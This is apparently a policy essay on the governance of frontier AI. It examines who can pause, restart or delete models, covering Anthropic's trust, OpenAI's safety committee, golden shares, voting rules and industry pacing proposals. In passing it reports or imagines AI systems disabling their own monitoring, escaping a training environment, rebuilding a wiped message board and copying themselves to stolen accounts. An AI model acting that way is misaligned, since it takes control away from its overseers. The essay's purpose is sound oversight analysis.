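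Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The failsafe appears to survive, but under different control. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Ordinary investors have no comparable power, since according to the prospectus they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. The failsafe once protected investors from the trust, but now seems mainly to protect the founders and employees.

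This is not obviously worse for safety. Founders and engineers know more about a dangerous model than a pension fund does, and some of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. Their financial reasons for overruling a pause also differ. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4 percent of the company. If a pause reduced Anthropic's value by $20 billion, as in the earlier example, the trustees would lose nothing and each founder would lose about $280 million. But the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so each would personally bear only about $57 million of the loss.

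Employees may mind more, because they could lose a large part of their savings if the share price fell. They lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so a group that left for one in protest would give up its say over the trust. That weakens the threat of a mass departure only slightly, since the stock has no financial value.

The trust agreement also limits who may sue to enforce it. The voting trustees, Anthropic and the holder of the Class F share can sue. Outside shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes, not counting the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. Sharma explains that they must have held that much for at least a year and must keep it until the case ends.

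If the shares that count make up half of a company worth $1.5 trillion, the valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, 10 percent of them would cost $75 billion. Investors who first bought on the day of the listing, November 19, 2026, could not sue before late November 2027 even if they pooled their shares. People whom a model might injure have no right to enforce the agreement. If the trustees did nothing about a dangerous model, only the company and its founders would be entitled to object without a huge stake.

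### An imagined order to pause

Suppose an engineer tells Shah that a model in training has begun to disable its own monitoring and that management intends to continue the run. The trustees might not have learned of this otherwise. The charter that loops examined requires Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but continuing a training run is not obviously one of them.

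The trustees agree that the run should stop, but they cannot order this themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions, under terms that were then secret. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They must approve certain risk reports, but management may be able to proceed without such a report.

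So the trustees have to persuade the directors they elected, and replace them if persuasion fails. The table shows the order's path from there, based on who held each position in October 2026.

| Stage | Who could delay or reverse the pause | How |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees agree to act | Neil Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs | Asking for more evidence, or voting against |
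| The trust's directors take up the request | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | Deciding that a pause is wrong for the company |
| The board votes | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi | Voting against; Dario Amodei might also break a tie |
| Management stops the run | Dario Amodei and the engineers in charge | Delaying, reading the order narrowly or resigning |
| Insiders respond | The seven co-founders and the employees | Overruling the trust together |
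| Someone goes to court | The founders' holding company, Anthropic or a very large shareholder | Claiming that the trustees broke the trust agreement |

Electing directors differs most from ordering a stop in the second row. Directors must use their own judgement, and they could legally defend either vote. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they would probably know more about the model than the trustees did, and if they disagreed with the trustees, they might well be right.

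Delay matters too. In the earlier example, a pause worth $50 billion lost its value evenly over ten days. If the directors agree within two days, the pause is still worth $40 billion. If the trust has to find, appoint and brief new directors, and this takes eight days, the pause is worth only $10 billion, less than its $20 billion cost. The trust could shorten the delay by choosing replacements in advance, or by asking candidates how they would respond to a request to pause before it appoints them.

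A successful vote would leave Anthropic with financial problems that the trust does not control. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash as rent for its chips. A long halt could cause Anthropic to miss the targets just when it needed the money. Google's Class N shares carry no vote, but its funding gives it another way to influence the decision.

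The trust may be stronger than this suggests. A body that can dismiss most of the board will often get what it wants by asking, and management might pause a run to avoid a public fight. That depends on management believing that the trustees would dismiss directors. The trustees have appointed several, but there is no public record of them removing one. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character and pointed out that the founders helped select the first ones.

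### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It can appoint and remove every director of the company that develops OpenAI's models, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses four of seven. Under the agreement with California, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt a release directly, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do.

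In an emergency, the committee could act without first replacing anyone. If it decided on Monday that a model due out on Tuesday was unsafe, its order would bind the company even if the directors disagreed. California is also a party to the agreement, so a public official who answers to voters can complain if OpenAI ignores its terms. Nobody outside Anthropic is in a similar position unless they own a very large number of shares.

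But the agreement's express power to halt concerns releases. To stop a training run or an internal test, the committee would have to rely on its wider authority over safety procedures or ask the foundation to replace the company's directors. That authority might be enough, though OpenAI could dispute it. The committee's position would be clearer if the agreement also expressly covered training, internal use and restarts.

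Overlapping directors make the committee's independence harder to judge. Someone who sits on both boards knows what the company is planning, which partly solves the information problem. But that person may also have to reconsider for the foundation a launch they approved on the company's board. Admitting the mistake would be embarrassing and would disappoint colleagues at both bodies. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

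OpenAI has reduced the overlap where it matters most. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings without a vote, so he gets much of the information that a shared director would have, without having earlier votes of his own to defend. This seems better than full overlap or complete separation, and Anthropic's trust could copy it by sending a trustee to observe board meetings.

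The foundation also has money at stake. It owns 26 percent of the company, so a pause that cost OpenAI $20 billion would cost the foundation about $5.2 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. Its directors would not lose this money themselves, but they might find it easier to delay a model if they were not also responsible for grants that depended on the model's success.

### Too little or too much

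In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) place bodies of this kind in a small group they call mission guardians. Investors do not choose these guardians, but the guardians can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose. Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Charitable foundations control Hershey and Novo Nordisk, but their interests largely match those of the companies' other investors. Patagonia has a mission but no outside investors whose interests could conflict with it.

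Critics usually say that guardians will do too little. A company can pay its managers more when profits rise, but it cannot easily pay trustees for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that. Guardians therefore have little personal reason to resist investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians' lack of accountability can also lead them to do too much, which may damage their own cause.

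When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left the company with a separate board. Independent directors controlled that board, chose their own successors, and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private.

In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Customers, investors and several American states retaliated. According to Fortune (2026), state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings. Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars during the dispute and its chief executive left, though the company also had other troubles, including a failed takeover bid. In 2022 Unilever enabled the Israeli firm to keep selling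 the ice cream permanently, so the directors had hurt investors and brought about the result they most wanted to avoid.

The most useful lesson for a frontier model may be that an order to stop can fail when someone else controls the asset. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could announce that sales would stop, but Unilever controlled the business and found a way to continue them. A trust that ordered a model to stop would face the same problem if management could transfer the weights to a partner or a new company. Anthropic's rule that the trust must have advance notice of some transfers is therefore more important than it looks, but notice alone would not be enough if the directors approved the transfer anyway.

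Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's November 2023 crisis as a second failure of the same kind, because the directors endangered investors and because several safety-minded researchers later left. This example is less convincing because it assumes that the directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety, which the law firm's review disputed. Three companies are also too few to show how often guardians fail. The paper discloses that Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

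Their explanation of the failsafe is more persuasive. Investors who can dismiss the guardians do not have to fear that they will pursue a cause at great expense, so they are more willing to provide money. But the threat of dismissal will also make guardians hesitate to order anything costly. People deciding whether to use a failsafe will tend to give much more weight to what a pause costs them than to what it is worth to strangers. Suppose they overrule any pause that costs the company more than $10 billion.

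| Pause ordered by the trust | Worth to the public | Cost to the company | Should it stand? | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt over a minor risk | $5 billion | $20 billion | No | No |
| Long halt over a grave risk | $50 billion | $20 billion | Yes | No |
| Short halt over a moderate risk | $15 billion | $4 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Short halt over a trivial risk | $1 billion | $4 billion | No | Yes |

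The failsafe prevents the expensive mistake in the first row, but it also prevents the pause the public most needs, in the second row. A better rule might let a large majority of investors dismiss the trustees only after a waiting period, with the pause remaining in force until then. If the pause prevents most of the harm within a month, a two-month waiting period would preserve much of its value, and investors could still remove trustees who kept making bad decisions.

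### Rivals without a trust

Like a board, a trust can stop only its own company's models. Gans (2023), in *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, asks whether a socially minded developer can reduce the harm from other firms' products. Gans's model favours such a developer by assuming that the risks of artificial general intelligence are real, safe products are possible, and some funders will accept lower returns to fund them. Gans still concludes that the developer cannot minimise the harm.

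The developer cannot drive the unrestricted products out of the market or prevent them by launching first. Suppose 100 customers can choose between a safe model and an unrestricted rival, and 40 of them would pay an extra $10 a month for tasks the safe model refuses. Even if the safe model is free, the rival can charge those 40 customers up to $10 a month and keep them. The safe developer would have to pay them to switch. Because the rival can expect this income from the start, launching the safe model earlier does not make the rival's model unprofitable.

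Fried and Reiter reach a similar view for a different reason. They expect companies without guardians to take any profitable opportunity that a company with guardians passes up, so they think guardians at one or two companies will do the public little good.

Neither argument shows that a trust is useless. Gans's model is about harm from products that rivals sell, but a trust may also have to stop its own company's AI system from escaping a test or sabotaging its monitoring. A pause prevents that accident whatever competitors do. Gans's model also leaves out a developer's ability to publish what it has found or support laws that bind everyone.

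### A golden share

A government could hold a golden share to take part in the structure without owning the company. Such a share has little or no financial value but lets its holder veto certain decisions. Britain kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s. In the most relevant American example, the US government received a golden share in US Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, which was completed in June 2025.

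The terms let the president appoint one director. US Steel also needs the president's consent to cut promised investment, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants. The charter gives these rights to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

The government soon relied on the share. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the government would use its rights, and the company reversed its decision within days. This is better evidence that a holder's threat is believable than anything either AI trust can offer.

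A veto blocks changes, so it works well against a new release, a transfer of weights or a restart after an accident. It can't stop a model that is already running unless the terms require the company to renew consent regularly. The US government used its golden share in US Steel to keep a plant running, and a similar share in an AI company could prevent the developer from shutting down a model that the government wanted to keep. A golden share in a frontier developer should therefore let the holder order a halt but not forbid one.

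A single government director would learn roughly as much as the rest of the board, which may be little, as OpenAI's directors found with ChatGPT. The golden share would be hard for a company to take away, and its holder would be fully independent of the company's investors but not of the president. The political risks of the June 2026 directive would apply here too. A golden share might make them worse, because a written right to approve each release would give officials a regular opportunity to ask for favours.

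### Publicly appointed trustees

The other possibility is to keep a trust but let public bodies choose its members. The United States has tried something similar with auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. It is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints its members. The board inspects audit firms, can punish them, and gets its money from compulsory fees. A trust with the same features could send its own inspectors into a developer and would not depend on the developer for funds.

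| | Information | Independence | Accountability | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Advance notice of some actions, and what directors pass on | No shares, but trustees choose each other and founders helped choose the first | An annual commentary; few outsiders can sue | Founders and employees can apparently overrule it |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Reports from management, and an observer on the company's board | Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but other directors overlap | California can enforce its agreement | Investors cannot dismiss it |
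| Golden share | One seat on the board | Independent of investors, but not of the president | Voters and Congress | The company cannot remove the holder, but elections can |
| Publicly appointed trustees | Inspectors of their own, if a law provides for them | Depends on who appoints them and for how long | Appointing bodies, and hearings if the law requires them | Depends on whether officials need a good reason |

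There is slightly more accountability at Anthropic than the entry suggests. The company's yearly public benefit report ends with a commentary from the trust, where the trustees could at least record a disagreement (Anthropic, 2026). Publicly appointed trustees could be required to explain themselves to a legislature, including in private when the evidence was too dangerous to publish.

The rules for removing trustees are the hardest part to get right. Congress allowed the SEC to dismiss members of the accounting board only for a good reason. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010 because the president could not freely dismiss the SEC's own commissioners either, and so had too little control over the board. Since then the SEC has been able to remove members at will. It dismissed the board's chair in June 2021, a few months after a change of president. The next chair resigned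 in July 2025, after another change of president, at the request of the SEC's new chairman. Trustees who could expect the same treatment would probably hesitate to stop a model that the White House wanted.

A company could avoid this problem without a new federal body by writing public appointments into its own charter. Anthropic, for example, could let a scientific academy and a group of universities name three of its five trustees for six-year terms. The president could not dismiss these trustees, and neither the founders nor the other trustees could refuse to renew them after an unpopular decision. But whoever can amend the charter could undo the arrangement. The trustees would be credible only if the company gave up the power to overrule them, or at least accepted the long waiting period that would give a pause time to serve its purpose first.

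## Can the decisions be divided among several holders?

Several holders can share these decisions, but the best division depends on the decision. The harm from a mistaken pause is delay, so it makes sense to let any one of several holders order a pause. Deleting a model is permanent, so the holders should have to agree to it. Any division is much less useful if the holders all rely on the same information, or if rival developers carry on regardless.

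### Control that passes to someone else

A board could control a frontier model in normal times, with an outside body taking over after a defined event. Lending works in a similar way. A lender usually leaves a company alone while it keeps up its payments, and gains power over the company's assets if it defaults.

The theory behind this comes from *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992), which considers a wealthy investor and an entrepreneur who has a project but no money. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things, such as keeping the project going. Later, someone has to decide whether to continue, and the right choice depends on how well the project is doing. The contract can't describe the project's condition directly, but it can refer to a signal that a court can check, such as the year's profit.

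An entrepreneur who always had control might keep a failing project alive, while an investor who always had control might close a good one because the entrepreneur could not afford to pay the investor to keep it open. Aghion and Bolton show that it can be best to let a signal about the project determine who is in control. A published comment with the same title as their paper, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that this result holds only under an additional condition. In a later model by Yerramilli (2011), the investor either has control throughout or lets the manager keep it only if early results are good.

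An outside safety body has no money to pay a frontier developer to stop. Suppose that 5 percent of models are dangerous, that letting a dangerous one run causes society a loss of 1,000, and that pausing a safe one causes a loss of 10. The average loss is 50 if the board has control and never pauses, and 9.5 if the safety body has control and always pauses. Now suppose a warning signal appears for 95 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the safety body takes over only when the signal appears, the average loss falls to about 3.5.

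But the developer usually sees the signal first. If it can hide half of the signals, the cost rises to about 27. In this example, it would be better to give the outside body control from the start if the developer can hide more than about 13 percent of the signals.

A developer can also admit the facts and dispute what they mean, as the argument over OpenAI's "Critical" threshold showed. One remedy is to tie the transfer of control to events that the outside body can observe for itself. Loan agreements often treat a failure to deliver accounts on time as a default, so the lender does not have to prove that the missing accounts would have shown financial trouble. Similarly, control over a model could pass to the outside body if its inspectors lost access or the monitoring logs had a gap. The developer would need a short period to fix innocent faults, or it could lose control of its main product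 because of a broken server.

Even a clear transfer of control may change little. Dessein's *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances* models an entrepreneur who gives up control to show an investor that their aims are similar. As the entrepreneur's information advantage grows, the investor gets more formal control but interferes less. By that reasoning, a developer's willingness to grant an outsider emergency powers may be a sign that their aims are similar, but it is poor evidence that the outsider will ever use those powers.

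The outside body also has to be ready before it takes control. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should start hiring experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers now, because these take years, while avoiding heavy regulation. They would spend almost unlimited public money on these preparations. That may go too far, but a body that only started recruiting when it took control would be useless.

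### One vote to pause, two to delete

Holders can also share a decision at the same time. Suppose two holders, perhaps a company's board and an outside body, examine each model independently. Each misses 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones.

Suppose two judges each miss 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly stop 10 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either judge can stop a model, together they miss 9 percent of dangerous models (0.3 × 0.3) and stop 19 percent of safe ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both must agree, they miss 51 percent of dangerous models (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) but stop only 1 percent of safe ones (0.1 × 0.1).

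The table uses the same figures as before for a pause. For deleting a model that is already paused, it reverses which error is worse. Keeping a dangerous model in storage counts as a loss of 100, because someone might steal or restart it, and deleting a safe one by mistake counts as a loss of 1,000.

| Rule | Dangers missed | False alarms | Average cost for a pause | Average cost for a deletion |
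|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 10% | 16.0 | 96.5 |
| Either of two can act | 9% | 19% | 6.3 | 181.0 |
| Both must agree | 51% | 1% | 25.6 | 12.1 |
| Either can act, half their information shared | 19.5% | 14.5% | 11.1 | 138.7 |
| Both must agree, half their information shared | 40.5% | 5.5% | 20.8 | 54.3 |

Letting either judge act works best for a pause. A single judge does worse than pausing every model, which would give a loss of 9.5. For a deletion, requiring both judges to agree is far better than letting either act. However, never deleting would give a loss of only 5, so if the chance of danger is 5 percent, the model should stay in storage even when both judges favor deleting it.

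The case for deletion is a little stronger once the judges have already paused the model. If either judge can order a pause, about 20 percent of the models they pause are dangerous. Suppose the judges then examine fresh evidence, with the same error rates. Never deleting leads to a loss of about 20, and deleting only when both judges agree leads to a loss of about 18. The difference is small, so a developer that can store weights securely gives up little by never deleting them.

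These results depend on the judges making independent mistakes. In the last two rows, the judges see the same evidence half of the time, and then reach the same verdict. This nearly doubles the average cost when either judge can order a pause, and more than quadruples it when both must agree to a deletion. If they always relied on the same evidence, the second judge would add nothing. This is a serious problem for frontier models, because a board, a trust and a regulator may all be reading test results that the same engineers prepared. An outside judge with its own access to the model is therefore worth much more than one that only gets a copy of the board's papers.

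Adding a second judge can also make the first less careful. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, although any of them could have. He died ten days later. If relying on each other made two judges each miss 60 percent of dangers, together they would miss 36 percent, which is worse than one attentive judge. Each judge should therefore have to record a verdict on every model, even if the verdict is to let it run.

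### Who restarts a model, and on what evidence?

If the outside body can pause a model but the board can restart it without that body's agreement, the board can undo every pause the body orders. A rule that lets either of them pause a model must therefore also require both to agree before it is restarted.

Retraining is different because only the developer's engineers can do it well. But they also have the strongest reasons to declare that it has worked. The developer should therefore do the retraining, and an outside body should test the result and keep a locked copy of the original weights as evidence.

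A good test for restarting a model would first reproduce the original misbehaviour in the stored copy, then show that the retrained model doesn't misbehave under the same conditions or under new ones its developer has not seen. Fixing the immediate fault is not enough. After OpenAI wiped its agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting, according to the UN panel's account in Rosenbacke and colleagues.

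Such testing can take a long time. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. To show that it misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, the model would have to pass about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result means little if the model can tell when it is being tested. These limits are a good reason to restart in stages, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026, because an error does less damage when only a few trusted users have access.

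### Pauses that lapse, and who pays for them

A time limit could combine the advantages of the two voting rules. Either judge could order a pause of, say, 14 days, but both would have to agree to extend it. A false alarm by one judge would pause the model for only two weeks.

But the judges disagree about 42 percent of the dangerous models in the example. If nobody learns anything new during the 14 days, all of those models go back into use, and the share of missed dangers returns to 51 percent. So the time limit is useful only if the judge who saw no danger has to look again, with new evidence. If the judges still disagree and the possible harm is very large, it seems better to continue the pause until a third body decides.

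A developer might also ask for compensation, especially if the pause turns out to be needless. Compensation would protect the incentive to invest, the main concern of property-rights theory, and make developers more willing to report problems. In the earlier example, a 14-day pause cost the developer $700 million. Suppose the pause is certain if the developer reports a problem, but if it keeps quiet, there is only a 40 percent chance that someone finds out and orders the same pause. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $280 million, so without compensation the developer expects to lose $420 million more by reporting.

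A government could close that gap by paying $420 million to a developer that reports a problem promptly. It could instead fine a developer $1.05 billion for concealing one, which has the same effect and costs taxpayers nothing. Britain's bird flu policy works similarly to the payment. The government compensates farmers for healthy birds it culls but not for birds already sick, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early gets more.

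Full compensation for every pause would be a mistake, because a developer that lost nothing from a pause would have less reason to make its models safe. If the compensation came out of the safety body's own budget, that body would hesitate to order a necessary pause. A fund that all large developers paid into would avoid this problem.

### Protecting the person who says stop

All of these rules depend on somebody being willing to speak up. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite rocket launches, where each station is asked in turn whether it is ready and a single "no-go" holds the launch. They also cite Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it.

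Someone who stops a model needlessly suffers for it immediately and in front of colleagues, while the benefit of a justified stop may never be visible. Suppose a needless stop does 50 units of damage to an engineer's career and a justified one brings 10 units of credit. The engineer will stop the model only if the chance of danger is above 83 percent. If the company limits the damage to 1 unit, the threshold falls to about 9 percent.

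Rosenbacke and colleagues would record who raised each objection but show the names only to an outside supervisor. The public would see who made the final decision and whether anyone had challenged it. Any later review would judge the decision by the evidence available at the time, not by its outcome. They compare punishing bad outcomes to a system in which a surgeon keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. An AI safety body could similarly avoid the hardest cases or stop everything.

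Keeping objectors' names secret makes their objections harder for a developer to answer, so the developer should at least get the evidence behind them. Protection also has to cover people who say that a pause is unnecessary. Otherwise staff will learn that raising an alarm is always the safe choice, and alarms will become less informative.

### Orders to computing providers

A developer may ignore an outside body's order to stop a model, or be unable to carry it out. Perez proposes emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level, including the data centres where a model runs. Perez also proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI system at every point where that is possible.

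Giving a data centre's owner the power to shut down a model is attractive because the owner can cut it off without understanding it. A separate body can then judge the danger and have its decision carried out without the developer's engineers. The developer would also gain less from hiding a warning sign, because a provider can see a sudden rise in computing or network traffic that the developer has not mentioned.

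Relying on cloud providers to stop a model raises several difficulties. Amazon and Google rent computers to Anthropic and have also invested in it, so a stop would reduce both their rental income and the value of their investment. Google also develops its own models and runs them in its own data centres, so an order to the provider would go to the developer itself. And a provider may not know which of a customer's thousands of machines is running the dangerous model, while switching them all off could interrupt other software, such as a hospital's.

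Stopping a model usually requires orders to more than one provider. If it runs in three companies' data centres and each order independently has a 90 percent chance of working promptly, the chance that all three do is 73 percent. Nobody's list of running copies would include one that an agent had moved to a stolen account.

These powers therefore work best as a backup. The developer would stop the model first, because it can do so most precisely, and the provider would act if the developer missed a deadline. For that to work, developers would have to keep the authorities informed of where each model runs, and the law would have to protect providers from lawsuits by customers they had cut off. The provider should carry out an order but have no say in whether the danger is real, since it may compete with the developer as well as supply it.

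### Making rivals pause too

Dividing the decisions within one company does not restrain its rivals, whose progress can make a pause both expensive and nearly worthless. In July 2026 the industry began to say so openly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up the emerging view: "No single lab can afford to pull the brake alone."

The earlier figures illustrate the dilemma. Pausing alone cost a firm $20 billion. Suppose that $15 billion of this was business lost to its only rival, which it would keep if both paused. Each firm's expected loss from a disaster falls by $1.75 billion if only one firm pauses and by $8.75 billion if both do. The table shows one firm's net gain, in billions of dollars, compared with both carrying on.

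| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm continues | 0 | 16.75 |
| Firm pauses | −18.25 | 3.75 |

Both firms would gain from a joint pause, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If someone could impose a penalty of more than $13 billion for continuing, each would pause as long as it expected the other to. If a firm that cheated had only an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $26 billion. An agreement therefore needs both inspectors and penalties, and the penalties can be smaller if the inspectors are better at catching cheating.

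The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories wanted the ability to brake and did not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). That made it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign, but it left open who would decide when to brake.

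In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on September 3, state lawmakers called on the companies to negotiate a framework for pacing that third parties could verify.

In an essay published on September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and proposed coordinated checkpoints for the capabilities of new models. Sam Altman made the same commitment about evaluators for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, though Hassabis said the details still needed work.

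Permanent evaluators would make cheating much easier to detect. They could also act as the second, independent judge if they had the right to stop a model, but the commitment doesn't give them that right. Amodei also accepted that democracies will pace themselves only as far as they can without losing their lead over China, and thought the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have checked each other before, when the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites under a 1987 treaty. Copies of a model, however, are much harder for inspectors to count than missiles.

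### What would the companies measure?

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, or pretraining loss, as a possible trigger for a joint halt. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and a lower figure is better. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.

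Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not give a first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the table's terms, the penalty is zero. OpenAI did have some recent experience of acting alone. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost".

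OpenAI made a sacrifice by publishing its perplexity figures, because competitors can use them to judge how it is doing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the publication and considered perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought that perplexity had three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5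 had a lower loss than o3 and would have reached a limit sooner, although it scored 137 to o3's 149.

Kaplan also argued that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

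The first objection is partly a matter of degree, which Ivanov tried to measure in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with public weights, those at a fixed perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall. If that also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly because companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover. Halving the speed of progress would give inspectors more time but would fall far short of a pause.

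This is the signal problem from Aghion and Bolton again. A measure that developers can manipulate is a poor basis for transferring control, and the greater the consequences, the more pressure developers face to manipulate it. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Using several measures makes a review harder to avoid, provided that reaching the threshold on any one of them triggers it. If a review required reaching every threshold, a developer could avoid it by manipulating a single measure.

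### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among competitors to slow down may also be illegal. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products closely resembles one. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

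A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. AI companies could argue that a short pause to fix a specific danger differs from a ban on competing, but no court has accepted that argument for AI.

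On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

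Pachocki's version may carry less legal risk because, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. Companies do not break the law by behaving alike unless they have agreed to do so. But a company that has agreed to nothing can drop the limits at any time, and the more firmly the companies bind one another, the more their arrangement resembles a cartel. A law ordering all of them to pause would solve both problems, and it would leave the decision with someone other than the companies that profit from it.

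### Private ownership under public rules

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a different way to divide control. Companies developing artificial general intelligence would stay in private hands, with owners around the world, and the host government would keep the power to stop a model. Anyone could buy shares, including foreign governments, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for each country. The host government could block dangerous products or halt development until a company met safety standards. It would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

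Bostrom argues that property rights are more robust than institutions created for the purpose, and that rivals with a stake in a company have less reason to race against it. A nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's population who live elsewhere. He accepts that poor countries would have little influence under his model too, but thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

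Bostrom's model avoids the main weaknesses of state ownership, because the government would not be stopping its own project and the company could still challenge a bad order. The current American arrangement is already fairly close to this model, except that the government has made few of the promises the model includes.

Those promises are hard to separate from the power to stop a model. A halt that never ends can cost shareholders as much as a seizure, so foreign investors would want protection against long halts as well. Bostrom also suggests spreading data centres over several countries to make expropriation difficult. That would also make it harder to enforce a stop order given in good faith, unless the other countries had agreed in advance to enforce it.

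He leaves open whether there should be one leading company or several. If there are several, the prisoner's dilemma remains. A pause by a single leading company would remove much more of the risk, and the government could waive antitrust law to let that company buy its competitors. But everything would then depend on the judgement of one board and one government.

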